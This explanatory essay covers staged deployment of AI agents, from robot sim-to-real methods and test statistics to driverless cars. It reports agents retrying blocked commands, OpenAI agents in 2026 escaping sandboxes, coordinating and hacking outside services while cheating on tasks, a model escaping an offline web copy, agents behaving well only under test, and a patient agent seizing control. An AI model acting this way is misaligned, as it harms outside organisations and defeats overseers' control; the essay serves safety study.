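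The agent must also accept a refusal. OpenAI tested this with Auto-review, a feature of Codex in which a second model can block risky commands. After a block, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the decision in 5 per cent of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command, while OpenAI recorded no such attempts by Astra. When the software itself gave a warning, such as a message denying access, Sol looked for a way round it in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. Most of these situations had low stakes. But where an action cannot be undone and the agent might not accept a refusal, it is safer to withhold the tool.

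## Widening an agent's scope in stages

A developer can withhold a risky tool until there is evidence that the agent uses its existing tools well. Staged deployment turns this into a procedure in which the agent starts where it can do little damage and gets a wider scope only after it passes a test.

### The procedure

A staged plan has three parts:

1. A sequence of settings, ordered by how much damage the agent could do in each. It might run from a narrow simulation to a broader one, then to limited real use, and finally to wide use.
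2. A test before each step, with a pass mark that the developer fixes in advance.
3. A rule for going back, which says what kind of failure returns the agent to an earlier setting.

For the cleaning robot, the broader simulation could cover a thousand offices with different layouts. The robot could have to complete 3,000 simulated shifts without breaking anything before it enters a real room. It could then be sent back to the simulator after any injury, or after a second breakage within a month.

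The developer should set the pass mark early because it is tempting to excuse a failure after paying for the next stage. The developer also has to be able to return to an earlier stage. A company can take its robots out of a building, but if it publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), it can't recall the copies other people have downloaded.

In staged deployment, people usually decide when to widen an agent's scope. The rover that uses slope measurements to certify that new ground is safe also widens its scope gradually, but its algorithm determines when to move on.

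### What can widen

An agent's scope has several dimensions. The table gives examples for a software agent in an office.

| Dimension | Narrow | Wide |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | A copy of the company's systems with invented data | The live systems |
| Tools | Search | A browser, a command line and payments |
| Permissions | One project folder | Every account the user has |
| Unsupervised action | A person approves each step | The agent works alone overnight |
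| Users | Ten members of staff | A million customers |

A developer can separately widen what an agent is allowed to do, how many people it serves and how much it does without human approval. An agent that can only search might serve a million people, while an agent that makes payments might serve one accountant who approves every transfer. If the developer widens one dimension at a time and something goes wrong, the latest change is the most likely cause.

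Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. An agent that can read confidential files but can't send messages has no way to leak them. If the developer later lets it send email, a test of its emails alone would miss the risk of a leak. If an agent's scope has five dimensions with four levels each, it can go from the narrowest scope to the widest in 15 single steps, but there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible combinations, and developers will test only a few of them.

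Adding users can increase the harm even if the agent behaves as before. Suppose it makes a serious mistake in one task out of 10,000 and each user gives it ten tasks a day. With ten users, it makes a serious mistake about once every 100 days, and with a million users, about 1,000 times a day.

### The case for starting in a simulator

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues recommended simulated exploration because it gives an agent less opportunity to cause a catastrophe. But they thought some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, because simulators cannot perfectly capture many complex situations. An agent might therefore learn about danger in simulation and then explore more conservatively in the real world.

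"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes bounded exploration, which suggests how to choose an agent's first real setting. A quadcopter high above the ground can try almost any manoeuvre because a person or another policy has time to rescue it. The developer looks for a similar setting, where somebody can put right even the worst mistake.

Osogami (2025) argues in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* that people can often correct their mistakes before they escalate because people act at limited speed and scale. AI agents can act much faster and in far greater numbers, so a mistake may spread before anyone has learned from it. Widening an agent's scope in stages restores some of the time for learning from mistakes and correcting them.

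### From simulation to real robots

Roboticists have the most experience of moving agents out of simulators. Their main difficulty is the "sim-to-real gap", the difference between how a robot behaves in the simulator and in the real world. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, in which the robot trains in many versions of the simulator with different values for friction, weight and other physical properties.

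Training a policy on several versions of its environment makes it more robust, but the policy can meet a safety limit on average and still be dangerous in one version. Suppose the limit on its harm score is 10, and it scores 4 on a dry floor, 6 on a damp floor and 17 on a wet one. The average is 9, so the policy passes, but it would exceed the limit by 7 if the real floor were wet.

As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, add a surcharge to the cost wherever the versions of the simulator disagree:

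training cost = c(s, a) + λ × v(s, a),

where c(s, a) is the ordinary cost of action a in state s and λ sets the degree of caution. To find v, the algorithm asks several versions to predict the next state and calculates the variance of their answers. If four versions all predict that a car will end up at position 10, the variance is 0. If they predict 8, 9, 11 and 12, the average squared distance from the mean is 2.5, and with λ = 0.2 the action costs an extra 0.5. The robot therefore learns to avoid manoeuvres whose results depend on details that the simulator may have wrong.

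As and colleagues prove that a policy that meets the limit with a large enough surcharge also meets it in reality. How large the surcharge must be depends on how much the simulator differs from the real world. Nobody can measure that difference without real data, so the disagreement between versions of the simulator is used instead. This works best when the real world is close to the simulated ones. Like SOOPER's neural networks, the versions can all agree and still be wrong, for instance if none of them includes a loose carpet.

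The researchers trained policies for a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot entirely in simulation, then tested them on the real machines. Policies trained with domain randomisation alone met the safety limit in simulation but broke it by a large margin on both machines. SPiDR policies met it in both settings. On the car, SPiDR also earned more reward, because the policy trained with domain randomisation alone often drove too fast and overshot the target. When trained with RAMU, an earlier algorithm, at its default settings, the four-legged robot followed commands in 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest. With SPiDR, it completed every trial without falling.

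These results show clearly that passing in simulation is not enough. They are weaker evidence that SPiDR is reliable, because each policy had only five real trials on the car and ten on the four-legged robot.

Another approach adds a stage between the first simulator and the real world. Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022) did this in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, where they trained robots to find their way through rooms by camera. The middle stage, called the "Lab", is more realistic than the first simulator, and safety matters more there. It is a second, high-fidelity simulator that takes a lot of computing, according to As and colleagues. Each robot has one policy for reaching its goal and a backup policy for avoiding obstacles. The backup takes over based on a learned safety score, both in the Lab and in real rooms.

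Before the final step, Hsu and colleagues calculated a lower bound on how often the robot would succeed safely in rooms it had never seen. The bounds were between 70 and 90 per cent. They then ran the robot three times in each of ten real indoor spaces. A staged plan needs this kind of bound for its test, but a robot that might fail in three rooms out of ten is ready only for rooms where a collision does little harm.

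SPiDR's policy stops learning once it leaves the simulator. In the SPiDR paper, As and colleagues suggested combining such policies with safe exploration in the real world, which Wendl and colleagues later did with SOOPER.

### Closed worlds and a reversed curriculum

Some proposals apply stages to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a person's. In 2022, Jacob Cannell proposed that developers raise AGI agents inside closed simulations that contain no information about the outside world. Agents in a simulated low-technology society would know nothing about computers, so they would have little reason to suspect they were in a simulation. Developers could watch how the agents treated each other, keep the designs whose agents behaved well, and repeat the process many times before releasing any agents.

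Cannell's plan depends on keeping the agents from learning about computers, simulations and AI safety tests. A language model trained on much of the internet's text has already learned about all three, so developers would have to train their agents without that text, which today's most capable systems rely on.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, proposed a curriculum that runs the other way. He ranked four ways to train an AGI from the safest to the most dangerous:

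1. Train a language model to answer questions.
2. Train an agent on limited tasks, such as games.
3. Train an agent on general tasks in large simulations over long periods.
4. Train agents in competition with each other.

Ngo thought that competition and open-ended worlds would make general intelligence easier to produce, because they force an agent to learn broad skills. They could also teach it to deceive or to pursue large-scale goals. He suggested starting with competition and moving to safer methods as the agent became more capable, so that it would do its most advanced learning under the methods least likely to make it dangerous.

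This could work if the safer methods are difficult mainly at the start, when the agent knows almost nothing. It also requires the agent to lose any harmful habits from the early stages. Ngo was very unsure whether it would, and suggested that developers might have to find and remove the part of the network responsible for pursuing goals. He also noted that developers of language models usually go in the opposite direction, from predicting text to reinforcement learning.

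The two orders are compatible because Ngo's curriculum is about how an agent trains, while staged deployment limits where it may act. A developer could train an agent first on competitive games and then on answering questions, and only then start widening its access to the real world.

### How many runs a test needs

Suppose an agent completes 3,000 independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate that the test fails to rule out at 95 per cent confidence is the one for which this chance is 5 per cent:

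(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001.

The agent could therefore still fail about once in 1,000 runs. If the developer then releases it for 100,000 runs, it could fail about 100 times despite its perfect test record.

After n runs without a failure, an agent's failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. The table shows how many failure-free runs a developer needs to rule out a given rate.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
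|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | About 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | About 4.7 million |

Showing that the rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many runs. If a run lasts ten minutes, 3 million runs would take one robot 57 years. A thousand simulated robots could finish in three weeks, so simulation will usually provide far more evidence than real use.

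The runs also have to be independent and typical of what the agent will do next. If a developer runs 30 scenarios 100 times each, the 3,000 results mostly show how the agent handles those 30 scenarios. Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely. An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 5 per cent chance of passing the test by luck. If its developer makes a small, useless change after every failed attempt and tries again, the chance of at least one pass in 14 attempts is about 51 per cent. The pass mark therefore needs a rule about retesting.

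The same arithmetic gives the strongest reason for gradual release. After n runs without a failure, the failure rate is probably no more than 3/n, so the next n runs should produce at most about three failures on average. A developer who doubles the total number of runs at each stage can go from 3,000 to about 100,000 in five stages. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the developer will almost certainly see a failure in the first of these stages and should expect about three, whereas going straight to 100,000 runs would produce about 100. Gradual release helps only if people notice the failures and can tolerate about three of them, so it does not help when even one would be unacceptable.

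### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a good real-world example of staged deployment. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, tests its software in simulation and on a closed course where staff act out hazards. Its cars then drive on public roads with a safety driver at the wheel who can take over. In 2017 it began tests in Arizona with nobody at the wheel, and in 2020 it opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area. It later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities. Waymo added new types of road separately, and didn't offer the public rides on freeways until late 2025.

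California's rules for self-driving cars have similar stages. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for public use.

Waymo reported that its cars had driven 127 million miles with no human driver by September 2025. In the most detailed comparison, which covers the first 56.7 million miles, Waymo's researchers found 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians, than estimated for human drivers in the same cities. The peer-reviewed paper appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. A separate comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, found 92 per cent fewer claims for bodily injury. Waymo's staff helped write both studies, so neither was fully independent, but insurance claims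 come from other people and don't depend on the company's account of a crash.

This record is good evidence about injuries but much weaker evidence about deaths. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, so they would cause only one or two in 127 million miles, too few for a useful comparison. Two researchers at RAND, a research institute, calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers.

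Cruise, a driverless-car company owned by General Motors, shows how an agent's scope can be narrowed after it has been widened. In August 2023, California let the company charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Later that month, one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and Cruise halved its fleet at the state's request. On 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

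Three weeks later, the state suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver but let it continue tests with one. Cruise soon stopped all its driverless cars in the United States. It started again in Phoenix in 2024, first with people driving and later with safety drivers, but General Motors stopped funding the service at the end of that year.

The regulators could send Cruise back a stage because the stages already had separate permits. But they needed accurate information, and Cruise later admitted that it had given federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging. A rule for returning to an earlier stage is unreliable if the only party that can report a failure would lose by reporting it.

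### Limits on unsupervised action

Osogami, a researcher at IBM, proposes regulating AI agents by how many actions they may take before a person has to intervene. Existing rules often rely on the amount of computation used to train a model, which Osogami argues is a poor guide for agents that get much of their ability from reasoning and planning while they work.

The argument for counting actions starts from the claim that designers can exclude actions that are dangerous by themselves, such as launching a weapon. The remaining danger is that a long sequence of harmless-looking actions adds up to a disaster. An impact penalty could detect this only by measuring the state of the world, which is impractical in an open-ended setting, but an agent's actions are easy to record.

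In its simplest form, the rule lets an agent take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk. Developers would submit to a regulator a list of the actions the agent may take, the limit on the length of unsupervised sequences, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. They could count only actions that affect the outside world, such as a call to another program, and ignore the agent's private reasoning. When several agents work together, the limit would apply to their combined actions.

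Nobody could test every sequence, though. With 20 possible actions, there are about 10 trillion sequences of ten. Developers would have to rely on a sample, and a capable agent might choose a sequence that the sample missed. The process would also be slow. If each extra action required 3,000 successful runs, going from 10 actions to 100 would take 270,000 runs. Osogami says the delay is intentional.

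A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as one action. An agent with a command line can write a script that changes a thousand files and run it with a single command. Osogami answers that an agent whose actions are too open-ended to check individually isn't ready for release. This is consistent, but it would rule out most coding agents in use today. An agent could also leave notes for its next run and continue a plan after the action count resets. Osogami raises a similar objection to limits on computation.

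The limit also has to stop the agent. Osogami suggests building it into the agent's objective, so that the agent either finishes in time or shuts down. An outside program that cuts off the agent's tools would be safer, because it would work even if training had given the agent a different objective. Osogami leaves open how to make agents stop reliably and has no solution for separate agents that happen to contribute to the same plan.

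Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose limiting agency, a property of the agent itself. They divide it into how rigidly a system keeps its preferences, how far it proceeds without asking anyone, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. They propose training simple detectors to estimate each property from a language model's internal activity, then adjusting that activity to increase or decrease the property. Regulators could require tests before release, set lower limits for sensitive uses such as power stations, and forbid any system above a certain level of agency.

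Boddy and Joseph's approach would let a very capable model work in a sensitive setting with little independence, and it might catch an agent that behaved well only on the surface. They acknowledge that they have not yet tested it. For now, a limit on the number of actions is easier to enforce, because an inspector can check it against a log.

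## What safe behaviour at one stage shows about the next

If an agent completes 3,000 test runs without a failure, developers can put an upper bound on its failure rate, but only for runs like those in the test. Whenever developers widen an agent's scope, they infer from its safe behaviour in one setting that it will be safe in a slightly wider one.

### Four premises

The inference starts from the observation that the agent did no serious harm in its present setting. It also needs four premises:

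1. The next setting resembles the present one in everything that affects how safely the agent acts.
2. The agent behaves the same whether or not it thinks people are testing it.
3. The present setting was truly closed, so the agent could not affect anything outside it.
4. If the agent fails in the next setting, people can survive the failure and correct it.

Suppose the cleaning robot has worked safely in one empty room and its developer wants to let it clean the whole floor. The floor may have a staircase, which the room did not, so the premise that the two settings are alike is doubtful. But the robot has no concept of a test, and the door of the room was shut. The step is still reasonable because a fall would damage only one robot.

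### When the next setting differs

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which developers trained or tested an agent and those it now meets. In the simplest case, the situations are the same but some become more common. Suppose the robot breaks something on one shift in 10,000 when the floor is dry and on one in ten when it is wet. If 1 per cent of its test shifts have wet floors, its failure rate is

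0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0011.

If the robot's next building has wet floors on 20 per cent of shifts, the rate rises 18-fold, to about 0.02, even though the robot handles each kind of floor exactly as before.

The first premise can be stated exactly. Let p(s) be how often situation s comes up in the test and q(s) how often it comes up in the next setting. If no situation becomes more than w times as common, so that q(s) ≤ w × p(s) for every s, the failure rate can grow by at most a factor of w. Here w is 20, so a developer who can rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 in the old building after 3,000 clean runs can also rule out a rate above 1 in 50 in the new one. But if only the new building has a staircase, p(s) is zero for the staircase, so no value of w satisfies the inequality and the test gives no limit on the failure rate in the new building.

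The sim-to-real gap adds a second kind of difference, because the same action in the same situation can have a different result, as it did for the race-car policies that passed only in simulation. Public release also exposes software agents to situations the developer never imagined. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a post on LessWrong, argues that no small team of testers, however skilled, can draw out everything a model will do once the whole internet has access to it. Developers would therefore need a margin between what they see in tests and what they are willing to accept.

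### Gradual progress

The agent may also change between stages, because developers often replace the model. OpenAI found that earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox, but a newer model often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside it. The earlier models' good record was therefore weak evidence of how the new one would behave.

Google DeepMind's safety plan relies on such changes being gradual. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not jump far ahead if computing power and research effort grow only gradually. They conclude that developers can test their methods on each generation of models and find false assumptions as they arise, and that for now developers need to prepare only for the abilities that the next few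 increases in scale could plausibly bring.

The assumption does not limit how much progress can happen in a year. Shah and colleagues think that AI systems might speed up AI research so much that people would have very little time to react to each new problem.

A particular ability can also emerge quickly while general ability grows smoothly. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* gives the example of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computing power.

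Danger can also rise abruptly when a dangerous ability depends on several steps all succeeding. If an agent must succeed at ten steps in a row to escape from a sandbox, and it succeeds at each step half the time, it escapes in about one attempt in 1,000. If its success rate per step rises to 80 per cent, it escapes in 11 per cent of attempts, and at 90 per cent it escapes in 35 per cent. A developer who counted only escapes would see almost none and then many, but measuring success at each step would give some warning. The assumption of continuity is therefore most useful to developers who test the parts of a dangerous ability separately.

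### Whether a simulation can cover enough

Both sides in a debate about closed simulations for AGI wanted developers to use them before release. The critic worried that the same learning program might produce a well-behaved agent inside the simulation but a dangerous one when given access to the real world.

The defender accepted that a simulation does not make an agent safe, just as a set of test images does not make a program good at recognising objects, because somebody still has to find a design that passes. But the tests could range from small acts of kindness to whole simulated worlds in which one agent gains absolute power and must decide how to use it, with magic as a safe substitute for technology. The defender expected good behaviour to carry over to the real world, arguing that intelligence and concern for others do not depend on the details of physics.

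The critic then asked whether the simulation would contain people. The defender thought it might at first but would not need to later, because the agents would learn to serve the values of many kinds of agent, and humans would be one more kind. The critic doubted that "recognise other agents and help them" is such a simple rule. A crude animatronic robot can seem alive to people, and an AI system that devoted itself to such a robot's interests would have gone wrong.

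The critic has the stronger case here. In a simulation without people, p(s) is zero for every situation with a person in it, and those situations matter most. Passing the defender's tests is therefore only weak evidence that a design is safe. The tests would still be worth running, because failing one is strong evidence of danger, and a design whose agents seize power in a simulated world should never be used outside it.

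### Behaviour under test

Shah and colleagues recommend staged deployment for mistakes, meaning harm that a system does not know it is causing. Ordinary testing works well for mistakes because nothing is trying to defeat the tests. For misalignment, in which a system knowingly acts against its developer's intentions, they instead rely on better oversight during training, and on monitoring and access controls designed as if the system were an untrusted insider.

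The difference matters once an agent can tell that it is in a test. Suppose an agent behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, and that this happens in a fraction r of test runs. Its failure rate when it suspects nothing is then

measured rate ÷ (1 − r).

The real rate is about 1.1 times the measured rate when r = 0.096, as in OpenAI's replayed tasks with GPT-6 Astra, and ten times the measured rate when r = 0.9. An agent that recognised every test would get a perfect score however it behaved outside the tests.

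The figure of 1.1 may be too low, because an agent can suspect a test without writing that down. The agent may also recognise the tests that matter most. If only 5 per cent of the tasks offered a chance to do serious damage and the agent recognised all of those as tests, its overall recognition rate could be low and the test would still be useless.

Evidence on whether behaviour changes between stages is mixed. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* compares how models respond to warnings in tests and in real use. Models that often reasoned about how they would be graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, since one might expect a model to behave better when it knows somebody is checking. Its experiments suggest that the difference depends partly on what the model thinks the test is for. For instance, a model that thinks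 a warning is part of a puzzle might try to get round it.

Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in production, so the tests remain useful for comparing models. They are less useful for predicting how often a model will misbehave after release, which a developer needs to know before widening the model's scope. OpenAI adds that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next, so a test can lose its value even if it doesn't change.

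### Closed settings that were not closed

A staged plan begins in a closed setting so that mistakes cannot hurt anyone outside. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on 898 very hard cybersecurity tasks. The agents ran in sandboxes, and the test gave them no direct internet access, according to OpenAI's (2026) update on the incident. Most were supposed to work alone.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents then found ways to reach the internet and exchange messages through a shared internal service. They shared discoveries, divided up the work, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that the agents hacked four other services, which it does not name.

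The agents were mostly trying to cheat on their tasks. There were 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Many agents had already found the required answer but wrongly believed that the grading program would check how they had obtained it, so they continued the attack even though it did not improve their scores. Other agents saw the messages and refused to take part, and at least one wrote that the activity was clearly unethical.

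OpenAI had run the tests with fewer safeguards than its customers' versions have, to find out what the models could do. It later measured how readily a model attacked infrastructure in these tasks, and found that the software and instructions used in ChatGPT could reduce this more than a hundredfold. The usual order of stages has a weakness here, because a developer who trusts the containment at the first stage may put the least restrained version of a model there. If the containment fails, that version is the first to reach the outside world.

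OpenAI had early evidence that its agents were not staying within their limits, but nobody used it to restrict them. Agents began leaving messages for one another during training in May, and late that month an internal team saw both the messages and forbidden internet access. In early July, security staff dealt with a related fault, rebuilt the affected service and allowed the tests to resume, because the leaders in charge did not know what the agents had been doing. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

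### What OpenAI paused

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused research-cluster runs in which its most advanced models could execute code. It shut down the internal research model that had led the attack. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer, while smaller ones continued.

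OpenAI also replaced live internet access during training with an "offline world", a stored copy of the web in which agents could practise browsing. On 20 September, a model escaped it through a configuration error. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models, the second pause in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

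Before it restarted training on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected the training systems to the outside. OpenAI fixed these and tightened its network restrictions. But METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched the ones affecting its production safeguards, though the two organisations had not verified this.

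Developers other than OpenAI also had this problem. Business Standard mentions disclosures by Anthropic and others that their models had attacked outside systems or acted on them without permission, and Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* also refers to reports of misbehaviour from Google. Anthropic delayed the first phase of training for new advanced models by six weeks. It told TechCrunch that the decision was independent of any incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

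Whether a sandbox can contain an agent depends on the agent. A sandbox that held last year's model may not hold this year's, and a developer cannot show that it will hold the new model by pointing out that nothing has escaped so far.

### Safety cases for training

Developers used to concentrate their checks on release, a stage the July agents never reached. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, but during development only for those at the higher "Critical" level.

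OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run with a frontier (most advanced) model. Ideally this would be a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases a goal, and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before.

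The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists what the guidelines ask for. Several items bear directly on the premises:

- Developers should track how often a model recognises that it is in a test, and set levels at which training must stop.
- The programs that grade a model should not see its reasoning, so that training does not teach it to hide what it is thinking.
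- Models from the current training run should attack the sandbox, subject to a safety analysis, so that developers can find and close the gaps.
- A live monitor should be able to pause a run automatically, and nobody should be able to alter the records of what agents did.

These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the wider procedure, in which a model moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff and then to public use, with a safety review before each step. In the research stage, OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring because it cannot yet trust the model. As the model gets more access, OpenAI has to rely more on its good behaviour. OpenAI no longer relies on sandboxing alone at any stage.

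OpenAI has also made stopping faster. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* describes a central system that can halt any research run within 35 seconds of the decision and blocks any agent without an approved safety case. In the September escape, noticing the problem would have taken longer than stopping the run. Fifteen minutes to raise the alert, three for a person to respond and 35 seconds to stop the run add up to more than 18 minutes, in which an agent acting every two seconds could take about 560 actions. The monitor can now order a halt itself, so there is no wait for a person if it recognises the problem.

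According to Engadget, OpenAI intends to restore internet access when better safeguards justify it, but has not said which improvements would be enough. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that the whole industry expand models' capability in stages, as well as their scope. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before building systems above each agreed threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does.

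OpenAI writes and approves its own safety cases, so it matters who else can check them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to internal models and records. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Together these claims are close to an outline of a safety case, and they do not depend on tests alone. But thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that this falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

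### Failures that nobody can correct

Even a good safety case has a gap where the next setting gives the agent a chance to do something final. In an essay from his series on how to solve the alignment problem, Joe Carlsmith calls this the challenge of "generalization without room for mistakes". His argument runs as follows:

1. At some point, developers who rely on an advanced agent's good motives will give it options that could let it escape human control for good.
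2. They need to know that it will reject those options.
3. The only direct test is to offer it the real options and see what it does.
4. If it takes one, nobody can go back and try again.
5. So developers have to infer its behaviour with dangerous options from its behaviour with safe ones.

Even after an agent passes one stage, a more capable agent or a new kind of option requires another step beyond what has been tested, with no more room for error than the first. There are also fewer safe ways to test more capable agents. An agent good enough at hacking may be dangerous to run on any ordinary computer system, and one good enough at manipulation may be dangerous to talk to.

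Carlsmith thinks that safe behaviour at one stage can still be evidence about the next. He can be confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, though the friend has never had it. Engineers landed people on the moon at the first attempt. An agent needs to be safe only with the options it will actually have, and if the first move to a new stage goes well, that is evidence that the method works. Developers can also test an AI agent quickly and cheaply in far more situations than anyone could arrange for a human being, and observe how each change in training affects it.

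But Carlsmith knows his friend partly because both are human. An agent that wanted to gain its developers' trust would behave well in every safe test, and the developers could not distinguish it from an honest agent by running more tests of the same sort. Carlsmith therefore wants developers to prevent models from faking good behaviour, and to use tools that reveal how models reason as well as tests of what they do.

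### Raising the stakes gradually

One reply is that a developer never has to raise the stakes sharply. In another exchange between two safety researchers, one argued that releasing a model in steps with gradually rising stakes is much safer than giving it an unprecedented and dangerous task. The other agreed, but doubted that a gradual path would always be available.

Whether small steps help depends on the agent. Suppose an agent will try to seize control only if its chance of success is at least 50 per cent, and successive stages give it chances of 1, 5, 20 and 60 per cent. It will behave safely at the first three stages and try to seize control at the fourth. An impatient agent that tried at 1 per cent would almost certainly fail, and its developers would learn that it was dangerous while they could still correct it. The agents of July 2026 resembled the impatient one. They left messages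 where people could find them, wrote out their doubts about whether they had permission, and gave weeks of warning. With such agents, gradual steps work well if somebody acts on what each step reveals.

Developers could also limit how much the agent itself changes at each step. One proposal gives every new policy a budget of KL divergence from a policy already known to be safe. This measures how differently two policies choose. In state s it is

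Σ π_new(a | s) × ln[π_new(a | s) ÷ π_old(a | s)],

where the sum runs over the actions a. The developer then averages it over the states that the agent visits.

The objection is that a budget guards against random changes but not deliberate ones, because a small change in the right place can be disastrous. Suppose a new policy differs from the old one only in a situation that comes up once in a million steps, where it always takes a disastrous action that the old policy took with probability 0.001. The divergence in that situation is ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9, so the average over all steps is about 0.000007. If a robot used to turn left or right with equal probability at every step and now turns left nine times in ten, the change is harmless, but its divergence is about 0.37, some 50,000 times larger.

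Developers still have reason to complete the earlier stages before moving to the fourth. Those stages would not expose the patient agent, but they can expose impatient or careless ones.

### Robots, software agents and stronger systems

How much a clean record is worth depends on the kind of agent that earned it.

| Premise | Robot with a narrow task | Today's software agents | Much stronger agents |
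|---|---|---|---|
| The next setting resembles the last | Often, and engineers can measure many of the differences | In part, since new users and tools bring new situations | Least where it matters, because new abilities create new options |
| Tests do not change behaviour | Usually | Not reliably, and the change can go either way | Developers could not tell from behaviour alone |
| The earlier setting was closed | Usually | Not always, as 2026 showed | Unsafe to assume |
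| People can survive and correct a failure | Yes, if they choose the setting well | Usually, though not always for the outsiders affected | Not if the agent can take control for good |

Staged deployment suits robots well. The weakest premise in their case is that the simulator resembles reality, and engineers can deal with much of that problem by first running the robot slowly in soft surroundings.

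For software agents, developers' best protection at present is that they can still recover from failures. OpenAI stopped its agents, repaired its systems and resumed training. But Hugging Face had no say in the experiment, and OpenAI has had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. When developers judge whether a failure is correctable, they should consider its effects on people outside the test.

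For a much stronger agent, all four premises could fail together for the same reason. The skill that lets it escape a sandbox may also help it recognise a test, gain options it had at no earlier stage, and prevent people from removing them. Its developers should then stop at the last stage from which they could still recover, unless they have evidence of its motives other than its good behaviour.
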